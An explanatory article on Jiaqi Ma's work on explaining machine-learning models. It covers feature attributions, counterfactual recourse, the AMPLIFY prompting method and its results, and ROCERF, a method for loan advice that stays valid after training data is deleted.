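# Jiaqi Ma's research on explaining machine learning models

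## Jiaqi Ma's explanation research and the kinds of explanation it uses

Jiaqi Ma is an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on machine learning, in which programs learn to make predictions from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Part of his research concerns explaining those predictions. When a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, or a language model labels a film review negative, the output comes from arithmetic on thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason by reading them. Ma and his co-authors, most often Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University, have worked on methods that compute a reason after the prediction is made, and on evaluating those reasons.

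### Career and papers

Ma earned a bachelor's degree in automation at Tsinghua University and a PhD in information at the University of Michigan, where he worked mostly on network data, rankings and recommender systems. He spent 2022–23 as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard and joined the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences in August 2023, as the school had announced in *Ma to join iSchool faculty* (2022). He began publishing on explanation during his year at Harvard. In spring 2023 he, Lakkaraju and Suraj Srinivas taught Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a graduate course whose syllabus covers almost every method described below.

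On his homepage Ma asks how to "operationalize regulatory principles such as explainability, fairness, privacy", which means turning principles that a law states in words into something a program can compute. He is listed first among the organisers in the 2023 and 2024 NeurIPS programmes for *Regulatable ML*, a workshop on this theme at one of the field's main conferences. The workshop's *Call for Papers* includes a warning that the principles may conflict with one another, and Ma has written a paper on one such conflict. His interests have since moved towards training data. In August 2026 the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announced, in *Ma receives NSF CAREER award* (2026), that he had received a five-year grant of $660,307 from the US National Science Foundation for work on data attribution, which explains a model's output by how much each training example contributed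 to it.

Several researchers publish under the name Jiaqi Ma, and the computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes them by number. The Illinois researcher is *Jiaqi Ma 0004*, and number 0001, at Michigan's School of Information, is very probably the same person during his doctorate. He now also uses an initial, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (2025), by Deng, Hu and colleagues, lists him as "Jiaqi W. Ma", the last of 28 authors.

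The explanation papers date mostly from 2023, and Ma's place in their author lists varies. In this field the first author usually did most of the work and the last is usually a supervisor. Ma shares first authorship with Satyapriya Krishna on *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, February 2023), which looks for advice to rejected applicants that still holds after other people's data is removed from the model. He is second author, after Krishna, on *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, May 2023), which uses a method called AMPLIFY to put explanations into a language model's prompt and raise its accuracy.

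Two student-led papers followed that summer, each with three equal first authors, then Ma, then Lakkaraju. In July, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured which words of a question influence a model's answer when it writes out its reasoning (*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*). In August, Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023) tried to stop explanations from leaking facts about the training data (*Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*). In March 2024, Ma was again joint first author, this time with Vivian Lai, on *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which released software for testing explanations on people. The language models in these papers, such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, are now several generations old, while the explanation methods are even older but less outdated.

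### Scoring the parts of an input

All of this work uses post hoc explanations, which explain the output of an already trained model without changing the model. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, such as a word in a review or a line in a loan application, by its influence on the output.

One way to get such scores is through gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number moves a little. Software can compute the gradients for every input number in one forward and one backward pass through the network. That is cheap compared with removing parts of the input one by one and rerunning the model, which can take hours for a single image, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural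 Networks*. The simplest gradient method uses only the size of the gradient and throws away its sign, so evidence for the output and evidence against it look alike. Gradient × input keeps the sign and multiplies by the input itself. For input number $x_i$ and output $S$, the attribution is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

An invented model that classifies the film review "dull plot, wonderful acting" illustrates the arithmetic. A real language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of hundreds of numbers, but this one gives each word a single number. It multiplies each word's number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and labels the review positive if the total is above 0. The gradient for a word is therefore its weight.

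| Word | Input number | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| plot | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| wonderful | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| acting | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 1.0, so the label is positive. That label depends on "wonderful", because setting the word's number to zero lowers the total to −0.8. Gradients alone would rank "plot" above "acting", but multiplying by the input reverses that order because "plot" has a small number in this review.

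In this toy model, the attribution equals the effect of deleting the word. In a real network it only estimates that effect, sometimes poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), describe gradient × input as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero, and point out that a gradient can be zero where the input still matters. Suppose a second model adds up the words' numbers but caps the total at 1, and a review consists of "superb" and "wonderful", with 1.5 each. The score is 1. Changing either number slightly doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero and gradient × input gives both words an attribution of 0, even though deleting both would lower the score from 1 to 0.

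Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) describes a variant for language models that compares two possible next words. It subtracts the gradient for the alternative word from the gradient for the word under study. The result shows, for example, why the model favoured "positive" over "negative", instead of why it produced "positive" at all. The AMPLIFY paper and the chain-of-thought study both use this variant alongside the ordinary version.

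LIME and SHAP need no gradients. They change the input and watch the output, which makes them usable on a model whose insides are hidden. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows for a text:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give the copies closest to the original the most weight.
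4. Fit a simple linear formula, limited to a small number of words, that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present.

The weights in that formula are the explanation. The review "superb, wonderful" has only four possible copies: both words (score 1), either word alone (1 each) and neither (0). If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.25, plus 0.5 if "superb" is present, plus 0.5 if "wonderful" is. Two weights of 0.5 are a clear improvement on two zeros, but the formula predicts 1.25 for the full review, while the model's score is 1.

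SHAP removes that discrepancy. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The method adds the words one at a time, records how much the score rises at each step, and averages each word's contribution over every possible order. Whichever of "superb" and "wonderful" comes first gets the whole 1 and the other gets 0, so each word's SHAP value is 0.5, and the values sum to exactly 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with every added feature, so in practice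 people estimate SHAP values from samples.

### Counterfactual explanations

A loan applicant usually wants something other than a list of scores. Take an invented bank whose model looks only at income:

score = 0.02 × income in thousands − 1

The bank approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant on 45,000 scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the bank says no.

Feature attribution methods can disagree here. Gradient × input gives income a score of 0.02 × 45 = +0.9, which suggests income counted in the applicant's favour. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant earns 60,000, income gets 0.02 × (45 − 60) = −0.3 and counts against the applicant. Both calculations are correct, but gradient × input compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, while SHAP compares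 them with an average applicant. A person who sees only the final number cannot tell which comparison was used.

A counterfactual explanation, also called algorithmic recourse, avoids the puzzle by giving the smallest change to the person's data that would turn the refusal into an approval. In their data-deletion paper, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju formulate this as finding the $x$ that minimises the distance $\|x - x_0\|_2$ while keeping $f(x) \ge 0$, where $x_0$ is the applicant's data and $f$ is the model. At the invented bank, the applicant needs another 5,000 of income to reach 50,000, where 0.02 × 50 − 1 = 0.

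Huang and colleagues use a shortcut for linear models. They divide the missing score by the sum of the squared weights, then multiply the result by each weight to get the change in that input. With income alone, this gives 0.1 ÷ 0.0004 × 0.02 = 5, as before. The shortcut becomes useful when more than one input can change. Suppose the bank also added 0.01 for every thousand in savings, and the applicant was still 0.1 short. The smallest change would then be 4,000 more income and 2,000 more savings, a distance of about 4.5 instead of 5. This may not be easier for the applicant, because the formula treats a thousand in savings as equally hard to get as a thousand in income. Somebody has to decide whether that is reasonable.

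### Prompts with worked examples

The papers on language models also depend on two ways of writing a prompt. A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the question it must answer. For instance, it might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with no label. The model picks up the task from the examples without retraining. Chain-of-thought prompting adds to each example a rationale, or text that gives a reason for the label, which leads the model to write out reasoning steps before its own answer. Suppose the question is whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after one person flips it and another leaves it alone. An ordinary example contains only the answer "no", while a chain-of-thought example first includes the reasoning that the coin was flipped once, which is an odd number of times. In early experiments,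 chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy substantially only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. It also required people to write the rationales, and AMPLIFY was an attempt to generate them automatically from post hoc explanations.

### Faithfulness, staying true and being useful

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that only a complete description of the model is entirely faithful, so they settle for local faithfulness, which means matching the model's behavior on inputs close to the one being explained. A locally faithful explanation can still look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the held-out messages. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". LIME was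 correctly showing that the model had learned from message headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The opposite case, a sensible explanation that does not match the model, is harder to catch. A model's own written reasoning is a likely example. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which chain-of-thought prompting with incorrect reasoning steps gave 80 to 90% of the accuracy gain that correct steps gave. This suggests that reading the steps is a doubtful way to learn how the model got its answer.

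Even a perfectly faithful explanation can go out of date. The applicant on 45,000 might spend a year reaching 50,000. Meanwhile, other customers ask the bank to delete their records, the bank retrains its model on the remaining records, and the constant in the formula shifts from −1 to −1.04. An income of 50,000 now scores −0.04, so the bank refuses the applicant again, even though its advice was correct at the time. Researchers measure this problem by validity, the share of counterfactual explanations that still lead to approval when people follow them.

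An accurate explanation may still not help the person who receives it, and no calculation on the model can show whether it does. One of the loan datasets in OpenHEXAI describes each borrower by 60 features, and a loan officer who sees an accurate score for each feature may decide no better than one who sees none. Ma and colleagues add that "help" can mean several things (better decisions, more trust in the model, a truer understanding of it) and that each needs its own study with human participants. More trust carries a risk, because an officer who trusts the model more will also follow it more often when it is wrong.

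## Using explanations to make a language model more accurate: the AMPLIFY method

Unlike the explanations described so far, which are for people, AMPLIFY's explanations are for a language model. The method finds the words in a question that point to the right answer and writes them into a few-shot prompt, to try to improve the model's answers to new questions of the same kind. Krishna and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2023. They wanted to spare people from writing rationales by hand, so AMPLIFY needs only questions with known answers.

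### The four steps

The first step is to choose a proxy model, a small open model whose explanations stand in for those of the large one. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were available only through an interface that hid their gradients, and computing gradients through GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have taken a lot of computation anyway. Krishna and colleagues used GPT-2 and BERT, older models with about 125 million and 110 million parameters. They normally fine-tuned the proxy first, training it further on the task.

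The second step picks the examples. The user runs the large model on a validation set (questions with known answers, kept apart from the test) and keeps the questions it gets wrong. The proxy then ranks these by a misclassification confidence score, or MCS:

$$\text{MCS}(x) = p(\text{wrong label} \mid x) - p(\text{true label} \mid x)$$

Both probabilities come from the proxy, so a high score means the proxy was also confidently wrong. The printed formula uses the symbol ŷ for both labels, and anyone who follows the usual convention of reading y as the true label would rank the examples backwards.

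Suppose the task is to label film reviews, and the large model has mislabelled these three invented ones:

| Review | True label | Proxy's probability of "positive" | Proxy's probability of "negative" | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great, another sequel nobody needed | negative | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| I cried for an hour, then bought a second ticket | positive | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Dull plot, wonderful acting | positive | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

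If the prompt has room for two examples, AMPLIFY takes the first two.

In the third step, a feature attribution method (gradient × input by default) scores each word by how much it pushes the proxy towards the true label. If a word has several tokens, the method averages their scores. It then keeps the *k* highest-scoring words, where *k* is normally five but is two in this example. For the first review, these words might be "nobody" and "another".

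The last step puts those words into a fixed sentence between each example and its label. The finished prompt looks like this:

> Review: Great, another sequel nobody needed. The key words: nobody, another are important clues to predict negative as the correct answer. Label: negative.
>
> Review: I cried for an hour, then bought a second ticket. The key words: second, bought are important clues to predict positive as the correct answer. Label: positive.
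>
> Review: The trailer was the best part.

The large model continues the text and tends to write its own key words before its label. In one published example, GPT-3.5 had to judge whether a red wire caused a short circuit. A black wire and a red wire had touched a battery at the same time, though only the black wire was supposed to. GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly when given plain or chain-of-thought examples, but with AMPLIFY's examples it listed clues such as "red wire" and "never supposed" and answered correctly.

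AMPLIFY prioritizes examples that the proxy confidently got wrong, so the key words from the third step are the best evidence for a label that the proxy rejected. These words also describe the proxy, and AMPLIFY doesn't check whether GPT-3 responds to the same ones. An AMPLIFY rationale is therefore better thought of as a hint to GPT-3 than as an explanation of it, and the only way to test it is to see whether accuracy improves.

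### The 2023 results

Krishna and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. Five come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models:

- Snarks: pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences.
- Causal Judgment: say whether a typical person would think one event caused another.
- Ruin Names: find the funny alteration of an artist's or film's name.
- Formal Fallacies: tell valid arguments from invalid ones.
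- Salient Translation Error Detection: say which of six kinds of error a translation contains.

The other two are CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz, and the coin-flip puzzle. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-3, plain examples | GPT-3, chain-of-thought | GPT-3, AMPLIFY | GPT-3.5, plain examples | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
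| Snarks | 52.7 | 61.1 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment | 55.2 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 |
| Ruin Names | 64.0 | 62.9 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Formal Fallacies | 53.6 | 50.8 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Translation errors | 48.2 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.3 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Coin Flip | 54.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
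| Average as printed | 56.8 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 |

(The seven chain-of-thought scores for GPT-3 actually average 59.4.)

AMPLIFY has the highest score for both models on every task. The abstract gives the improvement as "about 10-25%", which is too favorable, since half of the 14 gains over plain examples are below 10 points. The gains range from 2.2 points (GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA) to 27.8 (GPT-3 on Snarks). Some of the main results also seem to come from the best of several settings. The Coin Flip scores match a run with the contrastive version of gradient × input, while the default version gave 64.1 and 63.9. GPT-3's 78.6 on Ruin Names matches a run with seven key words, while five gave 76.4.

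Some of the larger gains come from very few questions. The paper doesn't give test sizes, but every Snarks score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 36 (91.6% is 33 and 75.0% is 27), so the test probably had 36 questions. GPT-3.5's gain on Snarks would then be six questions. If AMPLIFY corrected six answers and made no correct answer wrong, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected seven and made one wrong, the figure would be about 7%. The Causal Judgment scores fit a 38-question test, which would make GPT-3's gain there two questions. Rewording a template to suit Causal Judgment raised GPT-3's score from 60.5% to 63.1%, or one more question.

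On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AMPLIFY scored 27.4, above plain examples (22.7) but well below chain-of-thought (43.5). Krishna and colleagues replied that this shortfall was to be expected, because a list of influential words cannot convey a calculation with several steps. They present AMPLIFY as the better choice only for tasks that depend on understanding language, where good reasoning chains are very hard to write by hand. They also concede that AMPLIFY has the known problems of post hoc explanations, which can be unstable and can disagree about the same output when produced by different methods.

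### Where the gain comes from

An AMPLIFY prompt differs from a plain one in two ways: it contains different examples, and it has the key-word sentences. Krishna and colleagues varied the first while keeping the second:

| Examples in the prompt | Key words? | GPT-3 average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plain prompt | no | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Random | yes | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Most faithful explanations | yes | 64.3 | 69.7 |
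| Lowest MCS | yes | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Highest MCS (AMPLIFY) | yes | 67.2 | 72.7 |

When the examples were chosen at random, prompts with key words beat plain prompts by only 2.5 and 1.2 points. Choosing the examples by MCS added another 7.9 and 10.7 points. On these figures, the choice of examples helped much more than the explanations did.

That reading calls for caution because it is unclear from the description whether the random examples came from the whole validation set or only from the questions the large model got wrong. The whole validation set seems more likely. If the examples came only from the questions it got wrong, they should score between the lowest-MCS and highest-MCS picks, but the random picks actually scored 6 to 8 points below the lowest-MCS picks and 8 to 11 below the highest. If they did come from the whole set, selecting questions the large model got wrong matters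 much more than ranking them by the proxy.

Krishna and colleagues also do not report the crucial comparison, a run with AMPLIFY's chosen examples and no key words. The key words might therefore add a lot to well-chosen examples even though they add little to random ones. The number of examples also complicates the comparison with plain prompts. The best AMPLIFY prompts held ten examples, and the averages fell to 64.5 and 69.4 with five examples and five key words, but they do not state how many examples the plain prompts held.

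Faithfulness was measured by how much the output changed when the top-scoring words were disturbed. Choosing examples by this measure did worse than choosing them by MCS, and slightly worse even than choosing those with the lowest MCS. This casts some doubt on the idea that better explanations make better prompts.

The proxy model's own ability seems to matter little on some tasks. GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 38.8 on Snarks, where guessing gives 50, yet GPT-3.5 scored 88.8 with prompts built from it. Krishna and colleagues think GPT-2 understands enough language to pick useful words even when it cannot answer the question. Alternatively, the choice of words may hardly matter on Snarks. Fine-tuning did help on other tasks. Without it, average scores dropped from 67.2 to 62.2 for GPT-3 and from 72.7 to 65.4 for GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 did worse on Ruin Names, Formal Fallacies and CommonsenseQA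 than it had with plain examples.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of AMPLIFY itself on a model released in 2025 or 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) removed the proxy and had a small model generate its own explanations. They used models of up to 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Zephyr and Gemma), which are small enough to run attribution methods on directly. They also tried prompting the model to pick out the key words itself and to give a three-step explanation of the correct answer.

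They also tested plain prompts and the original AMPLIFY, with BERT as the proxy. The plain prompts apparently contained the same examples without rationales, since their scores change with how the examples were chosen. If so, this is the comparison missing from the 2023 paper. Across the three 7-billion-parameter models and five datasets, the published scores average 51.6 for plain prompts, 57.0 for AMPLIFY and 62.4 for the model's own three-step explanations when the examples were questions the model had got wrong. When the examples were questions it had got right, the averages are 53.2, 56.2 and 61.4.

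In Bhan and colleagues' study, the rationales helped and the choice of examples made little difference, nearly the reverse of the 2023 pattern. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Bhan and colleagues did not rank the mistakes by MCS. Most of their comparisons also come from single runs, some on fewer than 40 questions. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, rationales of any kind brought little or no benefit on average.

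In a separate experiment, repeated ten times on Mistral, random words from the question replaced the key words. Accuracy averaged 54.6%, about three points lower than with the real key words (about 57.6%). But on Snarks, with examples the model had answered correctly, random words did as well as real ones.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, went further in separating the parts of the prompt. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral, all from 2024, on six datasets, using explanations in full sentences instead of key words. Each prompt had six examples that the model had previously got wrong. Accuracy averaged 68.6% without explanations, 70.6% with the model's own explanations, and 77.0% with explanations by GPT-4o-mini. Most of the gain from GPT-4o-mini's explanations came from two tasks. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 80.1%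 on Snarks and from 67.1% to 90.0% on evaluating true-or-false expressions.

They then kept the examples fixed and gave each one an explanation that belonged to another example from the same dataset. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations, this lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on average, so the content clearly matters. But the average hides a large difference between tasks, which shows up next to their runs with the same examples and no explanations:

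| Task | No explanations | Matching explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Snarks | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |

Swapping the explanations removed nearly all of the gain on true-or-false expressions. On Snarks, explanations of the wrong sentences kept about four-fifths of the gain. AMPLIFY also had its largest gain on Snarks, and a proxy that could not do the task still produced excellent prompts. Perhaps the models improve there mostly because they write something about the sentences before choosing one. Telling the models to think step by step, without any examples, gave 75.2.

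Dhaini and colleagues also found that faithfulness was a weak guide for choosing examples. Picking the self-written explanations with the highest faithfulness scores beat random picking by about one point, and the study's two measures of faithfulness disagreed on roughly half of the explanations.

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models benefit from explanations of why an answer is wrong. The study gave seven models mathematics problems, each with a wrong and a right solution. Leaving out the explanation of the mistake gave better results in 88% of comparisons. The right solutions still included worked steps, so this is evidence against explaining errors but not against showing reasoning.

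In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. They grouped each model's errors by similarity and took one from each group. People then wrote an explanation of each error and revised it until it led the model to the right answer, and GPT-4o mini condensed the explanations into a short note added to every prompt. This raised accuracy over step-by-step prompting by 8.7 points on counterfactual reasoning, 1.6 on GSM8K and 12.0 on following instructions, an average of 7.4 (the paper prints 8.95). Picking the errors at random cut the average gain to 0.1. Giving correct solutions instead of explanations lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and using unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini lowered it by 3.8. In this setting, good examples and good explanations were both necessary, and writing good explanations required the human effort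 that AMPLIFY was designed to avoid.

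## Giving people explanations that stay valid when training data is deleted

AMPLIFY's key words are needed only until the language model answers, but a rejected loan applicant needs advice that stays valid for longer. Other customers' deletion requests can invalidate that advice, as they did at the invented bank. European law gives those customers a right to deletion and the applicant a right to an explanation. The bank can respect both rights and still leave the applicant with advice that no longer works. In *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a method called ROCERF to prevent this.

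### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to be forgotten, lets people have an organisation erase their data on any of six grounds, such as withdrawing consent, unless one of five exemptions applies. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) report in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that regulators found 205 violations of this right in the GDPR's first five years, about one every nine days.

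Article 17 does not mention trained models. Erasing a record from a database does not remove its effect on a model trained with it, and some legal scholars argue that continuing to use such a model could be illegal. ROCERF assumes that the bank retrains its model.

The EU Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that an explanation could be sufficient if it told people how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

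Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 before then. Neither law guarantees that an applicant who follows the explanation will be approved later.

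### How much damage a few deletions can do

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, measured the conflict between recourse and data deletion before anyone had a remedy. They used records of 21,790 US law students and a dataset of home-equity borrowers, and computed recourse advice for everyone whose predicted score was below the median. Then they looked for the training examples whose deletion would invalidate the most advice. Their main algorithm tested the effect of deleting each example, deleted the most damaging one, refitted the model and repeated this up to 14 times.

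According to the paper's abstract, removing two training examples can invalidate up to 95% of recourses. The paper is inconsistent about the number of examples removed. The introduction gives it as one, while the results section gives five for linear models and about nine for an approximation of wide neural networks. Even nine is very few in a training set of thousands.

However, these were the worst deletions the algorithms could find, and random deletions did far less damage. In a linear model, the most damaging examples to delete are those of unusual people whose outcomes the model predicts badly. Leaving such examples out of the training data from the start lowered the share of invalidated advice by up to six percentage points.

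### How ROCERF finds advice that lasts

An ordinary counterfactual explanation has to satisfy one model. ROCERF looks for the smallest change that satisfies every model the bank could end up with after deleting any $k$ of its $n$ training examples:

$$\min_x \|x - x_0\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{-S}(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every set } S \text{ of } k \text{ examples}$$

Here $x_0$ is the applicant's data and $f_{-S}$ is the model retrained without the examples in $S$. Checking this directly is impractical because it requires retraining the model for every possible $S$. With 1,000 training examples and five deletions, there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets, which would take 261 years at one millisecond per retraining.

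ROCERF therefore estimates the retrained models with influence functions. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe these as a first-order approximation of what happens to a model's parameters and predictions when a training example is removed or given slightly more weight. Training stops where the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Deleting an example removes its pull, and the parameters move to a new balance. The estimated score is

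$$f_{-S}(x) \approx f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \beta(x)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The gradient $g_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ pulls on the parameters. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. The term $\beta(x)$ measures how much the score at $x$ changes when the parameters change.

A very simple model shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a model predicts that everyone earns 50,000, the average income of ten customers, and one of them, who earns 140,000, asks for their data to be deleted. That income is 90,000 above the average, so the formula estimates that the prediction will fall by 90,000 ÷ 10 = 9,000, to 41,000. The true average of the other nine incomes is 40,000.

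Because the formula adds up a separate effect for each deleted example, the worst set is easy to find. ROCERF computes all $n$ influences, picks the $k$ most negative and adds them up. Trillions of conditions become one:

$$f(x) + \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{sum of the } k \text{ most negative influences}\right) \ge \delta$$

The number $\delta$ is a safety margin for errors in the estimate.

At the invented bank from earlier, the score was 0.02 × income in thousands − 1, and an applicant on 45,000 was told to reach 50,000. Suppose the bank has 1,000 training examples, expects up to five deletions, and finds that the five worst influences sum to −60. Those deletions would lower the score by 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06. With $\delta$ at 0, the applicant's score must reach 0.06, which takes an income of 53,000. That income would have been enough in the earlier example, where deletions lowered the score by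 0.04. But the applicant now needs a raise of 8,000 instead of 5,000, even if nobody asks for deletion.

The influences, which the example treats as constant, depend on the advice being considered, so ROCERF recomputes them during its search. It penalises advice that fails the condition, doubles the penalty until the advice passes, and then narrows the search to find the smallest penalty that still works.

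For regularised logistic regression, a common linear classifier, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju proved that ROCERF's advice can survive every possible deletion of $k$ examples. The extra cost compared with ordinary advice is at most

$$\frac{kC}{n\|\hat\theta\|_2}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the model's parameters and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. Large datasets therefore make lasting advice cheap. If the bank had 10,000 examples and the same five worst influences, the advice would be 50,300.

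The guarantee holds only if some advice satisfies all the models. Such advice may not exist, although the researchers always found some for linear models on their datasets. The bank must also guess $k$ and choose a large enough $\delta$, which depends in the proof on constants that are hard to work out in practice. For non-linear models, the theorem needs further assumptions, including limits on the gradients and a Hessian that is always invertible. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju acknowledge that complex models such as neural networks may not meet these assumptions.

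A bank might also use machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing a training example's effect from an existing model without full retraining. But the guarantee covers only retrained models, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes the accuracy of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

### The 2023 experiments

Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju tested ROCERF on German Credit (1,000 borrowers), COMPAS (18,876 US criminal defendants) and Adult (census data on 48,842 people). On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and computed advice for everyone in the test set with an unfavourable prediction. They then deleted a random 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% or 5% of the training data, retrained the model and checked whether the advice was still valid. They repeated this 100 times for each percentage, with $k$ set to 0.5% of the training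 set and $\delta$ set to 0.

They compared ROCERF with three other methods. SCFE searches for the nearest counterfactual, C-CHVAE for one that resembles real data, and ROAR for one that stays valid after small changes to the model's parameters. The table gives the average cost, which is the distance between a person's data and the counterfactual.

| Method | German Credit, logistic | COMPAS, logistic | Adult, logistic | German Credit, neural | COMPAS, neural | Adult, neural |
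|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| C-CHVAE | 8.51 | 5.93 | 3.79 | 4.45 | 5.98 | 8.83 |
| ROAR | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 3.84 | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| ROCERF | 1.35 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 2.76 | 3.07 | 4.06 |

With logistic regression, ROCERF's advice had 100% validity in almost every setting. SCFE's advice required the smallest changes from people, but much of it became invalid when only 0.5% of the training data was deleted. ROAR's advice required changes about as large as ROCERF's and was less reliable. The changes ROCERF required were larger than SCFE's by about 65% on German Credit, 12% on COMPAS and 10% on Adult. The ratio $k/n$ was the same on all three datasets, so a bank can't use it alone to predict how large a change lasting advice will require.

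The neural-network results are weaker. ROCERF clearly had the best validity on COMPAS, but its cost of 3.07 was almost three times ROAR's 1.09. On Adult it did about as well as ROAR on both measures, but its cost was four times SCFE's. On German Credit every method reached 100% validity after the larger deletions, so those results are a poor test of robustness. Only 27 people in that test set had an unfavourable prediction, and the researchers suspect that the retrained network approved all of them. They also ran ROCERF on linear approximations that LIME fitted around each person, not on the networks themselves.

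More generally, ROCERF is meant to withstand the worst $k$ deletions, but the experiments tested only random ones. In a random set, influences that raise the score partly cancel those that lower it. This is probably why advice designed to withstand deleting 0.5% of the training data usually stayed valid when 5% was deleted. A harder test would choose the deletions with the search algorithm of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Real deletions probably fall between random and worst-case, because people may request them in groups, for instance after a news story about how a bank treats one kind of customer.

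### When deletions do more damage together

ROCERF's estimate is also least reliable for groups of examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024, with Ma as last author) proves that picking the examples with the highest individual influence can miss the most influential group, even in linear regression.

One reason is that influence functions underestimate the effect of unusual examples, as with the customer earning 140,000. Another is that similar examples can amplify each other's effects. Suppose two of the ten customers earn 140,000. The formula predicts that deleting both will lower the average by 18,000, but the average actually falls by 22,500, to 27,500. Deleting two examples can also change a prediction less than deleting just one of them.

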